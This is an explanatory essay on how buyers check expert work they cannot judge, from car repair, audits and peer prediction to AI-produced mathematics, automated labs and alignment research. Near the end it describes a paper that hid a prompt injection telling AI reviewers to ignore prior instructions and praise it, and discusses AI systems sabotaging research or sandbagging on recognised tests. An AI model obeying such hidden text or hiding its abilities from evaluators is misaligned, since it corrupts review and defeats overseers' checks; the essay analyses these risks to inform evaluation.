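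Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer can tell whether the car runs again but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. The mechanic can therefore do too much work, or charge for work not done. Doing too little is riskier for the mechanic, because the customer will notice if the car still doesn't run. Some customers ask for the old part back, which shows that the mechanic replaced it, but only someone who knows about cars can tell whether it was worn out.

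A formal proof is a search good, because the buyer can run a proof checker before paying. A drug's class depends on the drug and on who is judging it. A painkiller is mostly an experience good. A pill that lowers blood pressure to prevent strokes is a credence good for the patient, who can't know whether a stroke would have happened without it. A regulator can find out whether the pill prevents strokes by comparing, among thousands of patients, those who took it with those who did not. A consultant's advice usually remains a credence good for everyone, because there is no identical company that ignored the advice to compare with. A company that closes a factory on a consultant's advice sees its later profits but not the profits it would have made with the factory open.

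Sellers of credence goods do take advantage of customers who know less than they do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city.

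Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested possible remedies on 936 people who played buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment and did not know which. The seller found out, chose a treatment and named one of two prices. In theory, the market should work well if sellers must solve the buyer's problem, or if they must charge for the treatment they actually provide. In the experiment, the first rule made a large difference. The second made little, as did letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition lowered prices, but sellers who were free to provide too little treatment often did so.

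The rule that worked requires someone who can tell whether the seller has solved the problem. That is easy with a car that won't start, but not with a soil survey or a closed factory.

### Random audits

The property firm could repeat a random selection of surveys and fine the contractor for any false report. Suppose a false report gains the contractor *g*, the firm audits each report with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. Cheating then costs the contractor *qF* on average, so a contractor who cares only about average profit will be honest if *qF* is greater than *g*.

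If *g* is $10,000 and *F* is $200,000, the firm has to audit more than 5% of reports to make false ones unprofitable. At 6%, the expected penalty is $12,000, so a false report loses $2,000 on average. Auditing 6% of the surveys adds $300 to the price of each, so the firm pays $4,300 instead of $5,000.

The rule comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters roughly as much as a guaranteed loss of $100. This suggests the firm could save money by raising the penalty, because with a $2 million fine it would need to audit only 0.5% of reports.

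This has limits. A contractor with $50,000 can't pay more than that, so the firm would have to audit more than 20% of the surveys, and hiring the contractor would no longer save anything. If audits miss half of the false reports they examine, the firm has to do twice as many audits. Heavy penalties for small offences can also encourage large ones. As Stigler remarks, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does.

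Honest contractors can also be fined for mistakes. If 2% of honest surveys fail an audit because of measurement error, a 6% audit rate and a $200,000 fine cost an honest contractor $240 per report on average, and the contractor will add that to the price. The cost would be far higher in laboratory biology. Even among the Brazilian replications that followed their protocols, at most 45% succeeded, so a fine for every result that failed to replicate would hit many honest laboratories.

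*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) proposes that auditors examine how laboratories work instead of repeating their experiments. The paper simulated 100 laboratories in which those that published most had the most successors. Without audits, careless work took over in 99.8% of the simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations, at an estimated cost of $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. But the main simulation assumes that auditors can see how many of a laboratory's findings are false, which is expensive to discover. Most of the benefit also came from assuming that laboratories work harder after they, or laboratories they are connected to, are audited.

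### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that checked audits against real measurements. The 473 industrial plants they studied had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the study, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

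An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could officially lose their licence, but the regulator hardly ever checked, so the expected penalty was close to zero.

For half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these visits. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the repeat visits, because the researchers made all the changes together.

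The repeat readings were observations that neither the plants nor their auditors controlled. They had to happen soon, because pollution changes and nobody can measure last year's smoke. The regulator also had to trust the agency that took the readings.

Checkers may stop checking if they rarely find anything. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, call this the *verifier's dilemma*. Suppose an inspector spends $500 checking each report and earns $5,000 for each false one found. Checking is profitable only if more than 10% of reports are false. If the audits work and only 1% are false, the inspector does better to approve everything unread. One solution is for the client to plant known false reports in 12% of the files, so that the inspector earns an average of at least $600 per check, more than the $500 it costs.

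### Harrison's timekeeper

A buyer who can't judge the work may still be able to measure what it achieves. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. A navigator can find longitude by comparing local noon with the time at home, because the Earth turns one degree every four minutes. A clock therefore had to be right to within two minutes at the end of the voyage, or just under three seconds a day over six weeks.

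John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent about 30 years on the problem. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, sailed to Jamaica in 1761 with his son William. After correction for its regular daily loss, the watch was wrong by about five seconds. The Board of Longitude, which administered the prize, replied that one good result might be luck and that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to judge.

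The second trial, to Barbados in 1764, resolved both objections. William stated the watch's daily rate before sailing, so that nobody could choose a convenient correction afterwards. Astronomers travelled ahead to determine the island's longitude from Jupiter's moons. After 47 days the watch was wrong by 39 seconds, about a third of the permitted error. One of the astronomers, Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method based on the Moon, and William complained about Maskelyne's role. The board nevertheless accepted that the watch had met the limit.

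The board could check Harrison's watch with a ship, a few astronomers and some months, without understanding how it worked. The prize succeeded as a way of delegating the inquiry because checking the answer took much less work than finding it.

The voyage could not show whether anyone else could make such a watch, and the navy needed more than one. In 1765 Parliament divided the reward. Harrison received the first £10,000 after explaining the mechanism, but to get the rest he had to show that other people could make copies. He thought this changed the terms, while his critics pointed out that the original law required a method to be "practicable and useful". Parliament gave him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80.

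### Paying for a drug by its results

Paying for results is harder when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In 2002 the UK health departments agreed to buy several expensive drugs for multiple sclerosis, a disease that usually gets worse over many years, on condition that prices would fall if patients did worse than expected. Hospital Pharmacy Europe describes a sliding scale, with a 20% margin of tolerance for the first two years and 10% after that to allow for random variation.

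Measuring the results was itself a large project. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* reports that 71 hospital centres enrolled 5,560 patients. Annual reviews were available for 88% of those who had been in the study for at least a year, but for only 72% of those who had reached three years. If the missing patients were doing unusually badly or well, the average for the others would be misleading.

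The first analysis, *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues), did not appear until 2009. It compared the treated patients with historical records of untreated ones and found that the treated patients had done much worse than predicted. According to Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, the agreed formula would have required the companies to pay the health service for using their drugs. But the committee in charge decided that it was too early to change any price, and the health service went on paying nearly the full amount. Critics estimated that the scheme cost about £50 million a year and that an assessment after two years could have saved £250 million, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme ‘a costly failure’*.

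The committee's caution was somewhat reasonable. Later analyses compared the patients with a different historical group, from British Columbia, and found that the drugs did slow the disease. The amount the companies owed therefore depended on which untreated patients the analysts chose for comparison. A randomised control group would have settled this, but the scheme was meant to give the drugs to everyone who qualified.

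### Bets settled later

A buyer can also ask experts to bet on a result that will become known later. Suppose an expert pays $100 times the squared error of a forecast. If the expert thinks a drug has a 70% chance of working, reporting 70% costs $21 on average, while reporting 100% costs $30 and reporting 50% costs $25. The expert therefore expects to pay the least by reporting honestly. The buyer doesn't have to understand the expert's reasons, but somebody eventually has to find out whether the drug works.

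Betting can help researchers choose which experiments to repeat. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues let psychologists trade on whether published findings would replicate, and the final prices correctly predicted 29 of 41 results. A buyer could take bets on many findings, test a random few and refund the rest, but this weakens the incentive to study each finding. If only one finding in 20 is tested, a bet with an expected profit of $30 when tested is worth $1.50 on average, which won't pay for much reading.

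The bet may also be on the wrong question. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next decade. Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, lost. Later calculations showed that Ehrlich would have won in most other ten-year periods of the century. The prices settled the bet but were poor evidence about whether the world was running out of resources.

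In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth made a similar objection to using bets and contests to find experts. A lockpicker can show everyone how easily a lock opens, but the lock may not be the weakest part of the building. Wentworth thinks buyers most need help knowing which questions to ask. His opponent replied that hiring the lockpicker would at least deal with the locks quickly and leave more time for everything else. That seems fair if the buyer already knows the locks are one of the problems, but a contest can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to include.

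### Track records

Instead of waiting to see whether the present answer is right, a buyer can look at how the seller's earlier answers turned out. A good record is evidence only if somebody learned the truth in those earlier cases. A customer who doesn't know that a repair was unnecessary can be satisfied with it and recommend the garage. This may be why reputation had so little effect in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

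Reputation works better for experience goods. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* argues that advertisements can describe search qualities directly, but that for experience qualities the main information they convey is that the brand advertises. A company that expects buyers to come back can afford to spend more on attracting them. But a seller of credence goods can keep its customers even if what it sells is poor.

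Sellers can also improve their record by choosing easier cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients to help people choose a surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded by operating on healthier people, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. Adjusting for how ill the patients are can help, but surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the records.

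Even an accurate record doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be correct. If a contractor expects to earn $100,000 from a client over the coming years, fear of losing that business deters a fraud worth $10,000 but not one worth $500,000.

### Rival experts

A second expert can check the first. In refereed learning, described earlier, one experiment settles a dispute between two provers if one of them is honest. Courts also use opposing experts, but without any guarantee that the dispute comes down to a single testable fact.

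Sellers can exploit customers' reluctance to seek a second opinion. Chiu and Karni model two garages that charge the same hourly price and can each see how much work the other has waiting. Taking the car to the second garage takes time and effort, which some customers mind more than others. A garage with idle mechanics gains by prescribing extra hours, because some customers will accept them without looking further. Chiu and Karni prove that fraud never disappears from this market, even though any customer could seek a second opinion.

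Rivals may also agree because they share a mistake. The medical faculty in Paris could have appointed twelve genuine rivals to its committee and still not learned whether cowpox worked, because none of them had tried it.

### Paying people to agree

*Peer prediction* schemes pay reporters according to how well their answers match, without checking those answers against the truth. Suppose two inspectors measure pollution at the same plants, half of which are clean, and each inspector is right 90% of the time. Paying them whenever their reports match would be a mistake, because both could report "clean" every time without inspecting any plants.

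Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a better rule in 2013. In a simple version, each inspector gains $100 if their reports on the same plant match, and loses $100 if one inspector's report on one plant matches the other's report on a different plant. Inspectors who always report "clean" gain $100 and lose $100, so they earn nothing. Honest inspectors' reports match 82% of the time on the same plant, when both are right or both are wrong, but only 50% of the time on different plants, so each inspector earns $32 on average.

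| What both inspectors report | Match on the same plant | Match on different plants | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | 82% | 50% | $32 |
| Always "clean" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| The opposite of what they measured | 82% | 50% | $32 |
| "Clean" if the plant's name begins with A to M | 100% | 50% | $50 |

The last row is for the case where half of the names begin with those letters. Inspectors who go by the alphabet never measure anything, yet they earn more than honest ones because they never disagree. The same would happen if both relied on one faulty meter. The rule rewards information that the inspectors share, whether or not it is about pollution.

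Zhao and colleagues note a related weakness in another scheme, in which a single reporter who reverses every answer still earns the highest possible payment. Their own design mixes in special items at a publicly known rate, but neither the reporters nor the payment system can identify them. Under this design, each reporter does best by being honest, as long as the others are honest. The payments still depend only on the reports, because the system never receives the true answers.

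### The oracle problem

Blockchains check computation automatically, but their users must still trust somebody about facts. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Many computers run the same program on the same input and compare the results, so no single operator can change the outcome. A farmer and an insurer might use a contract that pays $10,000 if less than 50 millimetres of rain falls in June.

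The computers can all confirm that 43 is less than 50, but none can determine how much rain fell. They can't rely on a website for the figure, since the site might show different figures to different computers, or the same false figure to all of them. Someone has to supply the number. Programmers call this source an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one is the *oracle problem*. A signature from a weather station shows where the number came from but not that it is right, since the farmer could have covered the gauge.

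Some oracles pay people to agree with the majority. The betting site Polymarket settles disputed questions through a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token vote on what happened. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose a small part of their stake. In March 2025, about $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders voted "Yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. Press reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder with three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance to users, but refused to give refunds.

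The contracts had counted the votes and paid the winners as programmed. Voters who expected the large holder to win had a financial reason to vote the same way, whatever they thought had happened in Ukraine.

### The Newgate experiment and Louis XV

Someone who wants an answer and has enough power can arrange the observations directly, without relying on experts. In 1721, during a smallpox epidemic in London, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had her daughter inoculated with smallpox, a practice she had seen in Constantinople. Caroline, Princess of Wales, was considering it for her own children but wanted evidence first. The Crown offered to pardon six condemned prisoners in Newgate if they agreed to be inoculated.

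The surgeon Charles Maitland inoculated three men and three women on 9 August, in front of about 25 medical men. All six survived and went free in September. One had apparently already had smallpox, so only the other five provided evidence about safety. To test whether the procedure protected people, the organisers sent one of the women, 19-year-old Elizabeth Harrison, to nurse smallpox patients in Hertford, where she stayed well. More trials followed on orphaned children, and in April 1722 two of Caroline's daughters were inoculated.

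The experiment showed less than its audience may have thought. Five people would all survive 90% of the time if the procedure killed 2% of patients, and 59% of the time if it killed 10%. With 95% confidence, five survivors rule out only death rates above about 45%. Harrison was a single case, and nurses sometimes escaped smallpox without protection. The prisoners' consent also meant little, since the alternative was hanging.

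But Caroline had found a way to learn something about a medical claim without deciding which doctors to believe. Louis XV could have done the same on a larger scale. Suppose he had offered a bounty and received 100 remedies. His officials could have given each one to three people who had never had smallpox, inoculated them with the disease, and passed the remedy only if none of them reacted. If 95% of unprotected people react, as assumed earlier, a useless remedy would pass only once in 8,000 trials. Even if all 100 were useless, the chance that any of them passed would be only about 1 in 80. A remedy that protects nine people in ten would pass 73% of the time.

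A king could find three hundred people for this trial, though at a 2% death rate about six of them would die from the inoculation, not counting any harm from the remedies. He would not need to tell Jesty from a faith healer. Wentworth's claim that money could not have bought the king the answer is therefore too strong, at least for a remedy that somebody was willing to submit.

The trial would have taken a month or two, and Louis died 13 days after falling ill, so he would have had to order it while he was still healthy. He would also have needed someone to propose cowpox, which Jesty tried only that spring and the surgeon John Fewster did not think worth promoting. A bounty might have changed Fewster's mind or prompted a dairymaid to come forward. The king would also have had to trust his officials, although he could have admitted hostile doctors as witnesses. Like Maria Theresa's trials,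 this one would have been too short to show whether protection lasted.

### Hardwig on trusting evidence one has not seen

Most people can't order a trial, and nobody can order one for everything they believe. In his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is the normal condition of rational people, experts included. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author had the time or the knowledge to do all of the work, and some of them could not have explained how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. His argument runs as follows:

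1. An expert has good evidence for a claim.
2. Another person has good reason to think that the expert has this evidence, but does not have it and perhaps could not understand it.
3. That person is more likely to be right by believing the expert than by working out an answer alone.
4. It can therefore be rational to believe something on evidence that one does not have.

If knowing something requires having the evidence for it, none of the 99 physicists knew the result of their own paper. Hardwig saw two ways to avoid this conclusion: either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any of its members. In a second paper in 1991, he added that the evidence is only as good as the character of the person who reports it. A scientist has to trust colleagues to be truthful, competent, careful and honest with themselves about what they don't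 know.

Michael Blais had replied in 1987 that scientists don't need to trust one another's character. They deal with one another repeatedly, and cheats lose the cooperation of others, so honesty is in their interest. Hardwig answered that science catches too few cheats for this to work, because researchers seldom repeat one another's experiments. The audit rule supports Hardwig, since the threat of losing a career deters little fraud if the chance of discovery is close to zero. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* describes laboratory research as still resting largely on trust, and notes that any laboratory can say it used random assignment and blinding. But audits could raise the chance of discovery, which would strengthen Blais's argument.

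Elizabeth Fricker objects to trust without evidence and argues that listeners should watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence, believing only speakers who show none. This is reasonable advice for dealing with neighbours and shopkeepers, who talk about subjects most people know something about. It helps less with specialists, because a confident fraud may show fewer signs of doubt than a careful scientist.

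In 2001, Alvin Goldman offered a more detailed answer, listing five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: how well they argue with each other, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and what their track records are. He regarded agreement as weak evidence when the other experts merely repeat what one of them said. He thought track records were the most promising, because a novice can sometimes check a claim that only an expert could have made. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

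Goldman's reply is consistent with Hardwig's conclusion, because the novice who has seen the eclipse still lacks the astronomer's evidence for the next prediction. It also adds a way to support the second step of the argument. Similarly, the property firm that audits 6% of its surveys has good reason to believe the other 94%, though it knows those sites only from the contractor's reports.

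## Research by AI systems in fields with and without a cheap check

An AI system can now produce hundreds of research papers in a day, so people who rely on such a system face the property firm's problem with its 200 soil surveys on a much larger scale. If the effort of checking limits what people can safely delegate, research by AI systems should be easiest to rely on in fields where results are easy to check.

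### The verifier's law

In 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a checker scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A checker that takes one second per answer can score 86,400 answers in a day, while a trial that takes three years scores only one answer in that time.

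Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. In his example of a claim that is slow to verify, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The table applies his conditions to that diet and to a formal proof.

| Condition | Formal proof | Trial of a diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which answers are good | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Only if people agree which health outcomes count |
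| Fast: a check takes seconds | Usually seconds to hours | Years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, with more computers | Only with new volunteers for each diet |
| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | Almost no noise | A lot, because people differ |
| Continuous reward: answers can be ranked | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, by the size of the effect |

The diet clearly fails on speed, scale and noise. It does better than the proof on the last condition, a continuous score, but Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results also produces one.

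Some empirical questions are easy to check. Weather stations will show within a day, at no extra cost, whether a forecast of rain in Leeds was right. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key in advance, and decades of weather records give forecasters a very large one to train on. In 2023 Google DeepMind's model GraphCast beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

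The law is about training, but a buyer wants to know whether a particular answer is right. A model trained with a perfect checker can still make mistakes, so the buyer also has to check the finished answer.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

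Drug researchers could not work this way, because testing 4,000 candidates in pivotal trials, at a median cost of $19 million each, would cost $76 billion.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problem, as OpenAI does, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

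None of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, but these three did not. This is weak evidence for Lean, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and one failure striking at random would have hit a paper without Lean code about 55% of the time. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that a checker examines every step, including the signs.

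A Lean check also covers only the theorem stated in the code. Of 290 results that came with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed it did.

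Leech and colleagues describe how far two results from the release had been checked four days later. The first is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and somebody outside the company had already repeated the check. The second is that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof runs to 62 pages and depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had yet confirmed. If either is wrong, the proof fails, as happened with two of the withdrawn papers.

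### How much reading the manuscripts got

thezvi argues that the checking inside the model must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had turned up. That is reasonable for the famous results. It is less convincing for the rest, since a paper with no reported errors may simply have had no readers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

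Andrew Sutherland, whose files for the Riemann hypothesis proof came up earlier, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge how often the model's unchecked work is right, though it would not affect the validity of any proof.

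Even a formal proof can leave people with a lot to read. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. A wrong definition would probably make the list of groups wrong, in which case no proof would exist. A person still has to make this argument, which rests on plausibility.

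### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

Outside mathematics, an idea is often much easier to propose than to test. For example, suggesting a diet of bison and broccoli takes much less work than finding out whether it works. AI makes proposing ideas even easier, so untested ones can pile up.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up each discipline to the extent that researchers can remove its validation bottleneck, starting with formal subjects because tools like Lean have made checking easy.

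The cost of testing limits how much AI can save by generating ideas. Suppose an idea in cancer biology costs $10,000 to come up with and $53,000 to test, the average cost of an experiment in the replication project described earlier. If AI makes ideas free, the cost of each tested idea falls from $63,000 to $53,000, or by 16%. Unless the ideas also get better, no change at the idea stage can save more than that.

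Testing better ideas would save more money. If one idea in ten is right, each confirmed finding takes ten tests on average and costs $530,000. If AI raises the share to one in five, the cost per finding falls to $265,000, even though each test costs the same.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports scientists' ratings of how novel, feasible and likely to be true various hypotheses were. Some of the hypotheses came from the scientists' own papers and others from AI. Ratings like these take little effort to collect and may help researchers decide what to test first. They can't replace the test, because a false hypothesis can look just as plausible as a true one.

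### A-Lab's new materials

Having a robot do the testing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated powders and put the products in an X-ray machine. Machine-learning models interpreted the X-ray patterns, and the system tried another recipe if the yield was poor.

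Within weeks the chemist Robert Palgrave disputed the results. He, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. A computer prediction puts each kind of atom in its own fixed position in the crystal. In a real powder, two metals may be scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists may have made that disordered version decades ago. The two versions have almost the same main X-ray peaks, but the ordered one should also have some faint extra peaks. The automatic analysis could accept a pattern without them.

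Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a human expert could have analysed the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later corrected the paper, and its title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.

The critics used X-ray patterns that the team had already published, so the resource-intensive part of the check was done and they didn't have to make anything themselves. The mistake was in how the team had interpreted the patterns. If the patterns had left the question open, a different kind of measurement might still have been necessary. As with the milkmaids, more data of the same kind don't help when two explanations predict the same data.

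### Antibodies designed by AI

AI predictions have also passed laboratory tests. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported on Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to latch on to its targets. For each of 52 target proteins, the company made no more than 20 of the model's designs and measured whether they attached to the target. About 16% of the designs did, and half of the targets had at least one design that attached. The process took less than two weeks.

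Earlier computational methods had succeeded about once in a thousand designs. With Chai-2, a laboratory needs about six tests for each success instead of about a thousand. This makes a round of 20 tests worth doing, even though each test is no cheaper.

The 16% success rate is an average over very different targets. If every design for every target had the same 16% chance, a set of 20 would contain at least one success 97% of the time, but half of the targets had none. A customer with a new target should therefore expect a chance of at least one success closer to 50% than to 97%.

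The tests established that certain proteins attach to certain targets. Checking whether any of them would make a good medicine requires trials in patients, which take years and usually cost tens of millions of dollars. Two claims about the same molecule can therefore differ greatly in the time and money needed to check them.

### References that nobody looked up

An easy check is useful only if somebody runs it. It takes about a minute to look up a paper's reference in a library catalogue, which the author does not control. Yet Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 and indexed in the medical database PubMed cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* notes that the team used AI to help check nearly 2.5 million papers, so journals could presumably do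 the same before publication.

AI can do the checking badly too, especially if an author tries to fool it. Retraction Watch also describes a biomechanics paper in which a figure concealed an instruction for AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a reviewer who passed the file to a language model might never have seen it. The journal retracted the paper.

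### When the experiment is a program

Most experiments in AI research consist of running code, so an AI system can do them without a laboratory, and anyone with the code and enough computing power can repeat them. This should make the research easier to check, but running the code does not settle what the result means.

The claim "this program, with this data and this seed, scores 71.3" is computational and can be checked by rerunning the program. "This training method is better" is a much broader claim. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, and a researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing, the best of the 20 will beat the true average by about 0.9 points by luck. Repeating that run with the same seed gives the same gain every time. If the researcher reran that change with 20 new seeds, the average gain would be close to zero. But those runs take as much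 computation as the original search, and someone has to think to request them.

The comparison can also be unfair. A researcher who uses 50 runs to adjust the new method and none to adjust the old one may report an improvement that comes from the adjustments. The code runs correctly in both cases. To notice the problem, a reader has to know what a fair comparison looks like and find out which runs the write-up left out.

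Companies test ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, but they want to know what will happen in the large model. They can't find that out by rerunning the small experiment. A fully specified training run of any size is in principle a computation, but in practice the company may have no cheaper way to check a claim about the large model than to train it. If the claim concerns data that nobody has collected yet, it is empirical in the ordinary sense.

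### Can anyone outsource alignment research?

The stakes are higher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Several AI companies hope to have AI do much of this work. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

Wentworth had argued against such plans in March of that year. In his view, a buyer's understanding limits what they can get, even from a more capable AI. One of his examples is a client who asks an AI for a simple design for a fusion power plant. The design works, and the AI answers every question truthfully, but the client never thinks to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build a bomb. Also, if people train an AI by rewarding research they approve of, they will get research that appeals to them, even where it is mistaken.

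This is the same objection Wentworth raised to finding experts through bets and contests, and it has the same limit. The Board of Longitude knew far less about clocks than Harrison did, but it still managed to buy a good one because it could test the watch on a voyage. Wentworth's argument is strongest where no such test is available.

In a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts the research by how hard it is to evaluate. In some of it, researchers try to improve a number, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitoring system catches. Some is ordinary empirical science, in which researchers form a hypothesis about how models behave and run experiments. The rest is conceptual, such as an argument about what a much more capable system would do, and has no agreed test. Carlsmith expects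 the first two kinds to be much easier to automate safely than the third. He suggests using results from the first two to improve how people evaluate everything else, for instance by testing whether debates between models help judges reach the truth on questions with known answers.

Wentworth could reply that the conceptual part is what matters. If researchers have misunderstood how a future system could go wrong, a monitor that catches 99% of the planted attempts may be designed to detect the wrong thing. In 2025 he said he is less worried about AI deliberately sabotaging research than about plausible work whose errors neither humans nor AIs notice. Carlsmith takes deliberate sabotage more seriously, though he also considers unintentional failures of evaluation.

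These worries call for different precautions. An AI that only makes mistakes will make them on test problems too, so a buyer can measure its error rate by planting problems with known answers. One that hides its abilities, or holds back on the questions that matter, may do well on any problem it recognises as a test. In that case, planted problems work only if they look like real ones, as with the molecules the buyer mixed among untested ones.

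Carlsmith's case is strong for a large amount of useful work. For example, researchers can find out whether a monitor catches planted sabotage without a theory of alignment. It is harder to draw conclusions about later models from tests of present ones. If a training method keeps a model honest in 1,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it is dishonest in fewer than 0.3% of situations like those tested. But that sample doesn't include a more capable model in situations where dishonesty would benefit it and nobody could catch it. Researchers can narrow the gap by testing a series of increasingly capable models, but they can't safely test the last one by letting it fail.

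### Data, laboratories and effort

The cost of checking is not the only possible reason why AI has done so much more in mathematics than in medicine.

Differences in training data might also explain why AI has done better in some fields than in others. Mathematicians have written a great deal, but so have biologists and doctors, so the amount of text can't fully explain the difference. The reliability of the data may matter more. Many findings in the biology papers that models learn from would not replicate. But AI has done very well where biologists have built up a large set of dependable answers. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. Replacing them at $100,000 each would cost about $17 billion. Data this reliable come from earlier checks, so the training-data explanation is largely the same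 as the one based on checking.

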